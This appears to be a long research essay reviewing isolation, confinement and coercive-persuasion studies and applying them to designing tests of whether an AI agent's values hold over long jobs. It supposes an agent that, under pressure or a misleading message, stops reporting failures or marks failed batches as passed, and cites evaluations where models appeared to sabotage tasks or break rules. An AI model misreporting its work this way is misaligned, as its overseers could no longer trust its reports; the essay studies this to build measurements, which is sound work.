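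Half of each group spent almost 24 hours lying in a dark, quiet room. They could eat and drink through tubes but were not allowed to sit up. The other half spent the time in Princeton, mostly in the library, and slept in the laboratory basement. Suedfeld told everyone that the experiment was about learning and that they would have to memorise a recorded passage, which they all heard once, in the dark. The passage made a strong case for Turks and then a slightly weaker case against them, so a careful listener should have ended up close to neutral or slightly favourable.

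The table gives the average shift towards a favourable view, in points. The last column is the extra shift that went with deprivation.

| Thinking style | After deprivation | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Intermediate | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Abstract | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| All | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The overall difference of 2.2 points is probably real but could be small or quite large, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.8. Better memory can't explain it, because both groups recalled about 42 of the passage's 72 ideas. But the deprived students rated the passage itself more favourably, perhaps because they welcomed any interruption.

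The deprived students were not converted, however. Their average score moved from 12.4 to 9.9, which is still inside the range Suedfeld had counted as neutral. Even the concrete thinkers ended at 8.7, just outside that range.

The evidence that a person's thinking style protects them against deprivation is much weaker than the averages suggest. Suedfeld concluded that abstract thinkers kept their immunity to the message while concrete thinkers became suggestible. The concrete thinkers' shift after deprivation was highly significant and the abstract thinkers' was not, but this doesn't show that deprivation affected the two groups differently. Concrete thinkers also shifted more than abstract ones in the comparison group, so they may simply be easier to persuade anywhere. The relevant figures are the differences in the last column, 2.9 and 1.7, which are 1.2 points apart. With ten students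 in each group and a variance of 9.38 within groups, the standard error of that gap is √(4 × 9.38/10), or about 1.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. Suedfeld's own test for such an interaction was not significant.

The experiment also doesn't show why the students shifted. Suedfeld had predicted that people short of information would seize on the first argument they heard. But the first argument was also the stronger one, so the students may have responded to its strength rather than its position. To tell which, he would have needed a version with the arguments in reverse order.

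The HumRRO and Suedfeld results together may mean that deprivation sways people with no opinion but not people with firm ones. However, the experiments differed in several other ways. HumRRO's soldiers could move around their rooms and choose how often to listen, and the purpose of their message was more obvious. Only an experiment that varied the strength of the initial opinion and held the rest constant could show whether it explains the difference.

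### Central and peripheral attitudes

An attitude is central if many of a person's other attitudes connect to it, and peripheral if few do. For most American students in 1963, an opinion about Turks was very peripheral, as Suedfeld himself said. He thought it unlikely that sensory deprivation could change strong attitudes about central matters.

None of the experiments described so far tested that, because none compared central attitudes with peripheral ones. Deprivation may also make attitudes less stable even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

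An experiment that measures only the average change in attitudes can detect persuasion but miss instability. If half of a group moves three points one way and half moves three points the other, everyone has moved but the average change is zero. HumRRO ran a pilot study in which isolated men heard no message, and found no significant change in their attitudes to Turks. If the analysis compared only averages, it could have missed changes that had no common direction. This matters for a model that runs in many copies, since a thousand copies could drift apart while their average answer stayed the same.

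Recent work on politics partly supports the idea that central attitudes are sturdier. *Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change* reports experiments with persuasive messages and surveys in which a total of 2,731 Americans answered questions repeatedly. Central attitudes were more stable over time than peripheral ones. Messages that attacked central attitudes also provoked more negative thoughts and feelings, and people had a lower opinion of the arguments. Yet the messages changed central attitudes about as much as peripheral ones.

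An attitude can therefore stay stable for months and still change when somebody argues against it. One possible reason is that people rarely hear a good argument against their central views in ordinary life, or avoid those who would make one. If so, isolation could be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with darkness, because an isolated person has nobody to agree with them and may hear from only one person. But these Americans were living normal lives, and the deprivation experiments used different measures, so the two sets of results can't simply be combined.

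### Expectation effects

By the early 1960s, people had heard what sensory deprivation was supposed to do to them. In *Preparatory set as a factor in the production of sensory deprivation phenomena*, Reed (1962) suggested that this expectation might help produce the effects. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied how people behave in experiments, argued that volunteers want the study to succeed and look for clues about how to help. Those clues include the instructions, the equipment and the forms volunteers sign.

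*Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes how Orne and Karl Scheibe tested this in 1964 by keeping the clues and removing the deprivation. Ten volunteers went through a medical screening, signed a form releasing the experimenters from liability, and heard repeatedly that the procedure was safe. They then spent four hours in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, food, water, optional arithmetic, and a red "panic button" to press if they couldn't stand it. A comparison group spent four hours in the same conditions without the screening, the form or the button, and were told they were controls. Afterwards the two groups differed significantly on tests of the usual deprivation effects, though neither had undergone sensory deprivation.

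This is a serious problem for any experiment that treats its deprived subjects, but not its controls, as people in danger. Orne said that deprivation might still have real effects, and more recent experiments suggest that it does. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (2014), by Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, compared 36 people at rest, in a secluded office, and in a room without light or sound. It reports that distortions of perception increased slightly in the office and further in the deprivation room. So seclusion alone doesn't explain all of the change, though the people in the deprivation room knew where they were. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* found initial evidence that such reports reflect a real change in perception and not just a greater willingness to report odd things.

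HumRRO ran its own check by showing 120 men the isolation rooms for half an hour and asking them to predict how four days there would affect 23 kinds of experience, such as restlessness, dreams and anger. Their predictions matched the actual results for only 5 of the 23 and contradicted them for 8. They predicted general mood much better. It is therefore hard to attribute the detailed results to soldiers acting out their expectations, though those expectations may have contributed to their overall complaints of misery.

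None of these checks dealt with attitudes, where the effect of expectations is harder to predict. A volunteer who guesses that the experimenter wants to change their mind might go along with it or resist. The experiment with Greeks and Armenians suggests that isolated soldiers resisted. Suedfeld sensibly used a cover story about memorising a passage, and none of his students mentioned suspecting anything. But he didn't ask them, for fear of arousing suspicion, so we don't know how many had guessed the experiment's purpose.

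Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, revisited Orne and Scheibe's experiment because many people had by then come to regard reduced stimulation as beneficial. Someone who enters a dark room hoping to relax is in a different psychological situation from a student in 1955 who has read about rocket ships and false teeth, even if the room is identical.

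### Who took part, and who stayed

The subjects of the main attitude studies were young male students or soldiers who had agreed to try isolation. HumRRO turned away men with a psychiatric history, and its volunteers seemed somewhat more stable than the men who declined. More than a third of those it isolated asked to leave early. Tests given after two or three days could include only the men who remained. Myers and colleagues think this makes their estimates too low, because the men who left had found isolation more stressful. That is plausible for stress but less certain for attitudes, since a man who walks out of an unpleasant experiment may also be good at rejecting what the experimenter tells him.

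The groups were small as well. Bexton had 31 students, and Suedfeld's analysis by thinking style depended on ten people in each group. Studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect, and those that find one often exaggerate it. The HumRRO attitude study was larger, and it was the one that found no added effect from isolation. Overall, the experiments support the modest claim that a day or so of deprivation can make people more receptive to a message, at least if they have no strong opinion already and don't feel manipulated.

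### From opinions about Turks to honesty

A value such as honesty should be harder to change than these attitudes, because it bears on many choices and connects to much else that a person believes. If Suedfeld was right that deprivation is unlikely to change strong attitudes about central matters, then a day in the dark should weaken honesty less than it changes an opinion about Turks. This is an extrapolation, because even a central attitude is a view of one particular thing, and none of the attitude studies tested whether people told the truth.

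The volunteers also just had to mark a scale, and none of them had to give up money or comfort to stay consistent. So the attitude studies are, at most, evidence about the lowest grade of survival, in which a person still professes the same view.

HumRRO ran one experiment in which answering correctly sometimes meant contradicting a group. Each soldier counted rapid tones and reported his answer after hearing three other men give theirs. The voices were recordings, and on 6 of the 18 problems they agreed on a wrong answer. The soldiers often gave the same wrong answer, but the 39 isolated men did so no more than the 40 others, even after three days alone. The less intelligent isolated men were again the exception and conformed more than the rest. This is the closest the record comes to a test of truthful reporting under pressure, and the result is mildly encouraging. But a man who repeated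 the group's answer may have come to doubt his own count, so the experiment isn't a clean test of honesty.

A change in attitude can change what people do even if their values hold. Suppose the records agent has worked for nine days without hearing from anyone, and then receives a message that a certain data check is known to raise false alarms. The agent has no firm opinion of the check and nobody else to ask. If it accepts the claim too readily, it will stop reporting the failures, and its evening reports will be wrong even though it cares about honesty as much as it did on the first day. The deprivation experiments give some reason to worry that a person in that position would accept the claim too readily. Whether a model shares this weakness depends on what causes it. A hunger for stimulation may well require a body and a nervous system. But if the cause is that people have heard little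 else on the subject, the same could happen to a model whose context contains little else about it.

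## What isolation and confinement show about conduct and norms

Sensory deprivation experiments produced little evidence about conduct, because the volunteers mainly filled in rating scales and left within days. People at polar stations, in orbit and in prison can spend months or years cut off from ordinary life, during which they have to work, share space and keep or break rules. Research on them therefore includes some evidence about conduct. But people aren't randomly assigned to these settings, so if they behave differently from people elsewhere, the cause may be the setting or the kind of person who ends up there.

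The settings also differ in how much control people have. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* groups polar bases, space stations and prisons together as abnormal places that people can learn to cope with. Polar and space crews have the most control, since they volunteered. Life rafts and harsh prison camps are more extreme, because people there have little control over what happens to them. Torture is a separate class, in which someone uses the conditions to harm people.

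### Antarctic stations

Palinkas's *On the Ice* summarises four decades of research on more than 1,100 Americans who spent a winter in Antarctica. Darkness and weather cut off the South Pole station from February to October. Most people's mood suffers. Among crew members interviewed in 1989 at McMurdo, a larger station on the coast, 62% had felt depressed over the winter, 52% had trouble with concentration or memory, and 48% were more irritable than usual. These problems were usually mild. About 5% of winterers develop a psychiatric disorder that needs treatment. That rate is no higher than in the general population, but winterers have all passed a psychiatric screening, so one would expect it to be lower.

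Of 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, 63% had more symptoms late in the winter than early on, but 28% had fewer. The men who improved tended to have little need for company or affection.

It was hard to predict who would struggle. In a study of 119 winterers, researchers measured personality, ways of coping and social support before departure, but only depressive symptoms at that point independently predicted depression late in the winter. Palinkas concludes that the conditions matter more than a person's stable traits. If the same is true of agents, it would be hard to predict an agent's conduct over three weeks from its record in conversation. But screening had already removed the people who seemed most likely to do badly, and traits predict less well when everyone in the group is similar.

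The stations' norms mostly held. Crews had rules against leaving dirty dishes or wearing outdoor boots in shared rooms. They valued cooperation and hard work and looked down on recklessness. A few members of McMurdo's search-and-rescue team once went up a nearby volcano for the weekend and told no one, because the trip broke safety procedures. Bad weather delayed their return, and the rest of the station ostracised them when they got back, since less qualified people would have had to go out and look for them if they had stayed missing. Isolation gave everyone a stronger reason to care about this norm, but it didn't stop the rescue specialists from breaking it.

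Crew members at the South Pole between 1992 and 1994 asked for and gave less advice as the winter went on. Palinkas thinks they held back because everyone faced the same strains and feared being burdened with other people's problems. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent has no such fear, but if it also stopped asking others to check its work, it would lose a source of correction when it had few others.

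A group's social structure may also affect its members' mood. One South Pole crew split into cliques that spent their free time in the biomedical area, the library or the bar. Throughout the winter, its members were more anxious, depressed and angry than those of a crew with one large core group. But the comparison included only one crew of each type, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

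Modern winterers are also well prepared. According to USC, Palinkas and Suedfeld found that some of the earliest polar expeditions suffered from "polar madness", with mutiny, cannibalism and suicide. Those explorers had worse food and shelter and were more likely to die, so isolation was only part of their problem. *Psychosocial issues in isolated and confined extreme environments* (Palinkas and Suedfeld, 2021) recommends better selection, leadership and training to prevent such declines on long space missions. Today's stations therefore show how screened volunteers with outside support cope with isolation, and they may cope much better than most people would.

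### Space crews

Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, measured the values of twelve men who each spent 168 to 215 days in orbit. The men filled in a questionnaire roughly 60 days before launch, about once a month in space, and 7 to 10 days after landing. They read descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how similar they felt to each one on a scale from 1 to 6. The questions came from Schwartz's theory of values, so they concern values rather than attitudes.

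The astronauts ranked universalism (concern for all people and for nature) highest, followed by benevolence, which in this theory means concern for the people one deals with regularly. Universalism did not change significantly during the missions. Benevolence fell until about the midpoint and then rose again. Power (status and control over others) and hedonism (pleasure for oneself) became more important and later declined.

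The results give a rough idea of the size of these changes. Sandal and Smith fitted a curve to the scores over nine sessions, the first before launch and the last after landing. For benevolence, the change between the first session and session t was

−0.21(t − 1) + 0.02(t² − 1).

This gives a fall of 0.36 points on the six-point scale by the fifth session, but by the ninth the score is only 0.08 points below where it started. The same calculation for power, with coefficients of 0.28 and −0.02, puts the score 0.64 points above its starting level at both sessions. These numbers are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, but they fit the direct comparison of scores before and after the mission, in which the only notable change was a greater emphasis on power.

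Sandal and Smith studied only twelve people and tested twenty effects, two for each of ten values. Chance alone would make about one effect look significant. Seven did, and the effects for benevolence and power were the strongest, so those are probably real.

A longer experiment on the ground found a similar fall in benevolence. In the Mars-500 project, six men lived for 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* explains that they were healthy volunteers with careers like those of astronauts, and that space agencies had chosen and trained them together. For *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, Sandal and Bye (2015) gave them the questionnaire every month. Benevolence, tradition and stimulation became less important to them, and self-direction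 became more important. All six finished the mission, although several reported low mood and a lack of energy in the last quarter.

Long confinement with the same few people is a better explanation for the fall in benevolence on the space station than crew changes, weightlessness or physical danger. Benevolence there was lowest around the time when three crew members left, three new ones arrived and the commander changed, so the men may have been adjusting to a new group. But benevolence also fell in the Mars-500 crew, which stayed the same throughout, and weightlessness and physical danger can't explain that fall. However, the Mars-500 study had only six subjects and no comparison group.

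It is less clear that the men's underlying priorities changed. According to one theory Sandal and Smith discuss, people play down values that they can't easily pursue in their current situation. In the Mars simulations, benevolence fell as crew members lost interest in group activities and wanted more privacy. After eight months with the same five people, a man might be less likely to see himself as someone who enjoys looking after his companions, but still care just as much about kindness in general. If so, the questionnaire detected a change in what the setting made attractive or possible, and the men's earlier ranking of values could return when they went back to their usual surroundings.

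Neither study measured whether the men helped one another less. Other research found that astronauts' journals contained fewer positive comments about their teams as missions went on, which suggests that relations got worse. Sandal and Smith also found that, for seven of the eight values they asked about, men who saw larger differences within their crew reported more tension over them. The differences may have caused the tension, or men who were already annoyed may have noticed the differences more. Overall, the men reported little tension, perhaps because they worried about their careers.

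The most general value stayed steady, while concern for the people close at hand fell. An agent that changed in the same way would speak as warmly as ever about human welfare but become less considerate towards the people and agents it worked with. Someone who judged it by asking about its broad principles would miss the change.

### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 hours or more a day in a cell with almost no company, and most did not choose to be isolated. Researchers agree that many of them are unwell, but disagree about how far isolation is the cause, because prisons tend to isolate people who are already mentally ill or in trouble.

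*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) followed 270 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. After a disciplinary hearing, some went into long-term segregation and others returned to an ordinary prison. Both groups included men with and without mental illness, and the study added another group from a psychiatric prison. About every three months, the men filled in questionnaires on anxiety, depression, hostility, psychotic symptoms and other problems.

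O'Keefe and colleagues expected the isolated men to get worse faster than the others. Instead, all the groups improved somewhat at first and then stayed about the same. In their summary, 20% of men improved, 7% got worse and most did not change. The isolated men had many symptoms, but they had them from the start, and so did most of the comparison groups.

Critics attacked the study almost immediately. Grassian (2010), in *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study*, argued that prisoners have good reasons to hide weakness, especially when researchers tell them the study is about how well they are adjusting to prison. Grassian also pointed to records of 37 psychiatric emergencies among the 59 mentally ill men in segregation, compared with 3 among the 33 mentally ill men in ordinary prisons. That is about 0.63 per man against 0.09, and Grassian put the odds of a gap that large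 arising by chance at about 1 in 5,000.

That calculation is less conclusive than it sounds, because it treats each episode as separate evidence, and one person can have many episodes. In the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017), one of the Colorado researchers replied that one man with a long history of self-harm had many crises. The records also counted some episodes in which a clinician had only mentioned past hallucinations. About twice as many men had crises in the psychiatric prison as in the mentally ill group in segregation. Even so, the researchers could have checked whether the men's questionnaires reflected their recorded crises, and the researcher who replied conceded that this comparison would have strengthened the study.

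A more serious problem is that the men had already spent an average of about 30 days in segregation before the first test. If most of the harm occurs in the first weeks, the study began too late to measure it, and the early improvement could be recovery from a crisis around the hearing. The groups also mixed, since some men left segregation during the year and some in ordinary prisons later went into it. *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, a commentary by Peter Scharff Smith, also raises this "contamination", which would make the effects of the two kinds of confinement look more alike than they are.

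One of the study's outside advisers defended the researchers' good faith in a piece published by Human Rights Watch (2011). Haney (2018), in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, thought the study's flaws so serious that people should disregard its results. That seems too strong. Although the study is poor evidence that isolation does no harm, it is fair evidence that men who remain in segregation for a year don't usually report getting steadily worse, at least under conditions like Colorado's, where good behaviour could earn a television or more family visits.

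Other studies point towards harm. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined five studies with a total of 4,517 prisoners. Those who had been in solitary had worse psychological symptoms by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61). If symptoms follow a bell curve, this means the average isolated prisoner was worse off than about two-thirds of the others. Luigi and colleagues found similar differences in mood (0.41), hostility (0.38) and psychotic symptoms (0.35). To reduce the timing problem, they used only the first three months of the Colorado data. Because prisons choose whom to isolate, these figures probably include some differences that existed beforehand. The overall difference rose slightly, to 0.51, when a study made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners was left out, which suggests that mental illness alone doesn't explain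 it.

None of this research measured values, but it offers some evidence about conduct, because prisons often use solitary confinement to punish or prevent violence and rule-breaking. Luigi and colleagues cite several studies in which it failed to reduce misconduct and some in which misconduct may have increased. Hostility or a feeling that the punishment was unfair could explain these results. In either case, a prisoner can still know a rule but have less reason to follow it.

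### Prison camps in the Korean War

During the Korean War (1950–1953), many captured Americans signed propaganda statements or confessed to crimes they had not committed. The popular explanation was "brainwashing", a supposedly new method of controlling minds. Edgar Schein, who interviewed the men on their way home, concluded in *Coercive Persuasion* that the so-called brainwashing was intensive indoctrination. WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing* records that the experts at a 1957 discussion in New York also rejected the popular explanation.

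Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, attributed the confessions to three conditions the captors created. Hunger, exhaustion and disease weakened the prisoners. The prisoners depended on their captors for food, sleep and medical care, and isolated men depended on them for conversation too. They also feared dying, never going home, or what might happen to their families. Albert Biderman, a sociologist who studied captured airmen, drew up a similar list of methods, including isolation, threats, occasional favours and the enforcement of trivial demands.

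Farber and colleagues thought that misery led to confessions because it made relief extremely valuable, and the captors could offer relief in return for what they wanted. A man who said the right thing might get food, rest or company. The relief was brief and hard to predict, and experiments on learning show that unpredictable rewards produce habits that last long after the rewards stop. The relief also kept prisoners hopeful, which the captors needed because a man who had given up completely was no use to them. The captors made some prisoners stand or kneel until they "decided" to cooperate, so that the pain seemed to be the prisoners' own choice.

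Isolation strengthened this process because the men could not check facts or moral judgments with anyone they trusted, and because they were so short of company that even an interrogation could be rewarding. Farber and colleagues suggest that ordinary social habits, such as answering when spoken to and trying to get on with people, made prisoners easier to influence. They cite the psychiatrist Robert Lifton's finding that many of the men who resisted most aggressively had marked antisocial tendencies. This is a concern for language models, because developers train them to be responsive and agreeable. A model doesn't get hungry or, as far as anyone knows, lonely, but it may still have a strong habit of cooperating with whoever is talking to it.

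How many prisoners gave in depends on the definition. By one standard, 15% of the American army prisoners cooperated unduly with their captors, but by a stricter one, which required active resistance throughout captivity, 95% fell short. Schein, quoted by Global Dashboard, said that most men had collaborated at some time by "doing things which seemed to them trivial", which the Chinese then used to their own advantage. Yet only 21 Americans chose to stay with the Communists when the war ended, and most of them later left China. Farber and colleagues doubted that all 21 had really been converted.

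Compliance means doing what someone demands while that person can reward or punish you. Conversion means accepting that person's beliefs and acting on them even after the pressure has gone. A false confession is good evidence of compliance but very poor evidence of conversion, because an airman who confessed to dropping germ bombs knew he had not done it. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, by Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, makes a similar point about other prisoners. These were able people of strong character with every reason to oppose their captors, yet they made plainly untrue confessions.

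The number who stayed is an imperfect measure of conversion. A man could have changed his politics and still gone home to see his family, and once there he had good reason to hide his new views. Some of the 21 may have stayed because they feared punishment for collaborating. But if the camps had converted prisoners on a large scale, more would probably have stayed.

An agent can do a lot of damage by complying with pressure, even if its values haven't changed. Suppose the records agent works under a coordinating program that controls its access to the tools it needs. The program restores access only when the agent marks a batch of records as passed, whether or not the batch actually passed. The agent might soon mark every batch as passed, but be completely honest again as soon as it works for someone else. Its owner would still have the false reports, but those alone wouldn't show that the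 agent had stopped valuing honesty.

### Guards in Stanford and at the BBC

The prison camps show what people do when others have power over them, and in two famous experiments researchers studied what happens to people who receive it.

In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and colleagues built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. They chose about two dozen healthy young men and randomly assigned each to be a guard or a prisoner. Some of the guards humiliated the prisoners, woke them at night and punished them with press-ups. Several prisoners became so distressed that the researchers released them early, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. One of the researchers was Craig Haney, who later criticized the Colorado study. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Craig Haney*, he has worked on the psychological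 effects of imprisonment since the experiment.

Thibault Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, used recordings and documents from the archive to show that the researchers helped shape the guards' behaviour. Before the experiment began, Zimbardo told the guards that they could make the prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless. The researchers gave them rules and a daily schedule, some of it taken from an earlier student project. The student who acted as warden urged a reluctant guard to be tougher, and said that this would help the researchers expose the evils of real prisons. For decades, textbooks presented the experiment as proof that the role of a guard is enough to make ordinary people cruel, but that conclusion requires the guards to have invented their behaviour themselves.

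Zimbardo replied that nobody had given the guards detailed instructions. That may be true, and some guards clearly went beyond anything the researchers had suggested. But the guards knew what sort of result the experimenters hoped for, the same problem Orne had found in research on sensory deprivation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a role alone affects people, but better evidence that some people will mistreat others if a respected authority encourages them and gives them a good reason.

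In December 2001, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison, which the BBC filmed and broadcast. They described it in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006). Five of the fifteen men were guards. The researchers told the guards to keep the prison running but did not coach them on how to treat the prisoners. Most of the guards felt uncomfortable with their power. They could not agree on how to use it and never became a united group.

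At first the prisoners had a chance of becoming guards, and some worked for it on their own. After the researchers removed that chance, the prisoners began to see themselves as a group with shared interests and to challenge the guards together. On the sixth day, they broke out of their cells and the old system collapsed. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune in which everyone was supposed to be equal. It soon ran into trouble because its members had no good way to deal with rule-breakers. Some of the men began to plan a new and much harsher regime, with themselves as guards, and the researchers ended the study after eight days.

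The guards in the two studies had similar roles but behaved very differently, so the role can't be the whole explanation. Reicher and Haslam think that people act on a role when they identify with the group it belongs to, and that leaders influence what the group believes its role requires. At Stanford, the experimenters acted as leaders and offered the guards a common purpose. The BBC's guards had no such leadership and did not form a group. This also explains why the danger returned near the end of the BBC study, when a few men shared a tyrannical purpose.

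Leadership and group identity can also support good conduct. *Leadership, adaptation, and group resilience* describes early friction between scientists and logistics staff on a Bulgarian summer expedition to Antarctica. Members later saw themselves mainly as one station team, which the study attributes partly to a leader who was both firm and approachable. The study relied on interviews and field notes, and many members were recalling a successful expedition, so they may have remembered it as more harmonious than it was.

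Neither mock prison can prove the theory. The guards and prisoners in each one influenced one another, so each experiment has a sample size of one group, regardless of how many men took part. The BBC's guards also knew that millions of people might watch them, which may have made them gentler. Zimbardo dismissed the study partly for this reason. Still, the Stanford guards' behaviour followed strong hints from the people running the experiment, so we can reject the simple claim that power alone made them cruel.

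Someone who gives an agent authority over others should therefore consider the agent's instructions as well as its title and permissions. An instruction to "be strict with the other agents, because lives depend on this project" could affect the agent's conduct more than the authority itself.

### What changed, and what came back

The table sorts the main findings by how easily each thing changed and what happened afterwards.

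| What people felt or did | During confinement | After return |
|---|---|---|
| Mood and concentration | Worsened readily, even among volunteers | No sign of lasting harm in polar crews; less certain after solitary |
| Concern for close companions | Fell readily in space crews | Close to its old level within ten days of landing |
| Importance of power | Rose readily on the space station | Still higher ten days after landing |
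| Concern for all people | No significant change on the space station | No notable change |
| Safety norms at polar stations | Mostly held, with some breaches | Not measured |
| False confessions and propaganda | Common under coercion | Few prisoners chose to stay with their captors |

The best evidence of recovery comes from a study of enlisted men in the US Navy. It compared 328 who wintered in Antarctica with 2,396 who had volunteered and passed the same screening but received other assignments because there were too few places. Palinkas reports that over an average of about five years, the men who had wintered had 20% fewer first hospital admissions. They also had fewer admissions for mental disorders, though that difference could be due to chance. The comparison is fairly good because both groups wanted to go, but the Navy may have sent the men it thought most suitable.

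Astronauts don't come home to quite the same conditions they left. Suedfeld and colleagues, whose work Sandal and Smith review, studied the values astronauts mentioned in memoirs, speeches and interviews. After their flights, the astronauts referred more often to power, spirituality and the good of humanity. The researchers suggested that returning astronauts may be thinking about how their experience could help their careers. People also treat them as celebrities, so the greater interest in power might reflect life after the mission as much as life in orbit. Published memoirs are also a doubtful guide, because their writers want to make a good impression.

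Recovery is least certain after solitary confinement. In a study of 229,274 people released from prison, which Luigi and colleagues rate as strong evidence, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as the others to die by suicide within a year. That figure accounts for age, criminal record, mental health treatment and other factors, but may not account for every earlier difference between the groups. How people return may also matter. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which prisoners released straight from segregation committed more new crimes, and more serious ones, than those who first spent time among other prisoners, but they also cite later work that questions the finding.

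## Designing a test of whether a model's values hold

Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to a winter at the South Pole, and the Colorado researchers first tested prisoners after about a month in segregation. With a model, researchers can start many copies from the same point, randomly assign them to conditions, and save each copy's context throughout. A good test has six steps: naming the value and the choices that would reveal it, measuring a baseline, changing one feature of the environment, keeping a matched control, hiding the test's purpose from the model, and measuring again after conditions return to normal.

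### Name the value and the choices

The test needs choices where acting on the value has a downside, such as when the records agent will have more work to do if it admits that a batch failed. Researchers should write down in advance which reports count as honest, dishonest or neither, because conduct that looks bad can have a harmless explanation.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the UK AI Security Institute, put 23 models into 11 invented workplace scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Some recent Claude models often failed to send it, but only when the scenario included a conflict between the AI's goals and people's. The models had often just asked the user to clarify the request first, although their failure to send the email looked like sabotage.

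Asking a model about its values is easier than testing its behavior, but its answers may not match its actions. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *Agent-ValueBench*, a set of 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task puts two values in conflict without telling the agent, and a judge model scores the agent's actions for signs of both. Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions. The priorities in the models' answers differed strikingly from those in their actions. Giving a model a questionnaire before a job and a practical test afterward could therefore show a large change in its values when there had been none. Using the questionnaire both times would avoid that error but could miss a real change in conduct.

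The length of an answer can also affect which values a test finds. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas involving 301 values. They inferred each model's priorities first from the action it chose, and then from the order in which it presented 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly. Priorities inferred from 10 and 20 arguments also agreed with each other better than either agreed with those from 5. Some of this may be an effect of the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. The models were also far smaller than those that now work for weeks. Still, a test can easily avoid the risk by keeping the format and length of answers the same throughout.

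The choices should also separate the value from habits that usually accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who, for example, always prefers a harmless option in formal language to a just option in informal language. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a harmless option in informal language or a just one in formal language. On average, the nine models tested followed the user's value rather than the language style 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Telling the models to follow the value raised the rate, but it stayed below 50%.

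The examples fit both readings equally well, so the models made no logical error in preferring the shallow one. The benchmark also measures how models infer a user's values, not which values they hold. But the same design would work for the records agent. The test should include honest reports that are blunt and untidy, and polished reports that leave out a failure. The judge is scoring tone instead of honesty if it rates those polished reports as highly honest.

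### Measure a baseline

The baseline should come from the same kind of job as the test, under ordinary conditions. Researchers should first compare two samples from the unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. On questions about self-interest, 2 of Kaplan's 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, as chance would produce at the usual 5% level. If many more had differed, something other than the model's values must have been varying. The server can also affect scores, which varied by up to about three percentage points between servers for the same unmodified model.

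A baseline can also be too good. An agent that reports every failure may be very honest, or reporting may have had too little downside for it. Researchers are then tempted to rewrite the scenario until lapses appear. Järviniemi and colleagues had to do this because they typically saw no violations in their first versions.

Rewriting a scenario until an agent misbehaves can produce a false result. Suppose researchers keep rewriting an isolation scenario until the agent lies in 6 runs out of 20, then remove the isolation and find that it lies in 2. Part of the drop may be luck, because they stopped rewriting when the count happened to be high. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their changes on random combinations of conditions and models, not just on the combination most likely to produce misbehavior. Running the finished scenario again on new copies of the agent, with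 and without isolation, would show how much of the difference was luck.

### Change one feature and keep a matched control

Suppose researchers want to know whether a lack of human contact makes the records agent less honest. Some copies hear from nobody for three weeks, while control copies do the same job and receive messages from a colleague. Those messages could also affect honesty by correcting or reminding the agent, or simply by adding text to its context. The colleague should therefore stick to small talk, and the isolated copies should receive automatic notices of about the same length.

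Irrelevant text can change how a model behaves. When Järviniemi and colleagues added irrelevant material to their scenarios, Anthropic's models broke the rules more often, Meta's less often, and Google's about as often as before. Without the notices, researchers might conclude that a model behaved differently because it was alone, when the cause was that it had less to read.

Researchers also need to keep the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in a basic harness to 8.48 in another, and conformity rose from seventh to second among Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities.

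Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as switching to a different family of models. Their comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares changes in single values with differences between models' averages over many values, and averages vary less. The individual changes are still large, and they are hard to correct for because the same harness can shift two models in opposite directions. One harness made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded and Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded.

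Reasoning before an answer can almost completely hide a change in a model's values. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice with varying shares of harmful answers. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on the self-interest questions than a version trained on correct advice if it reasoned first, but 30.4 points lower with reasoning switched off. If an operator shortens the reasoning in long jobs to save money, a baseline measured with full reasoning will be misleading.

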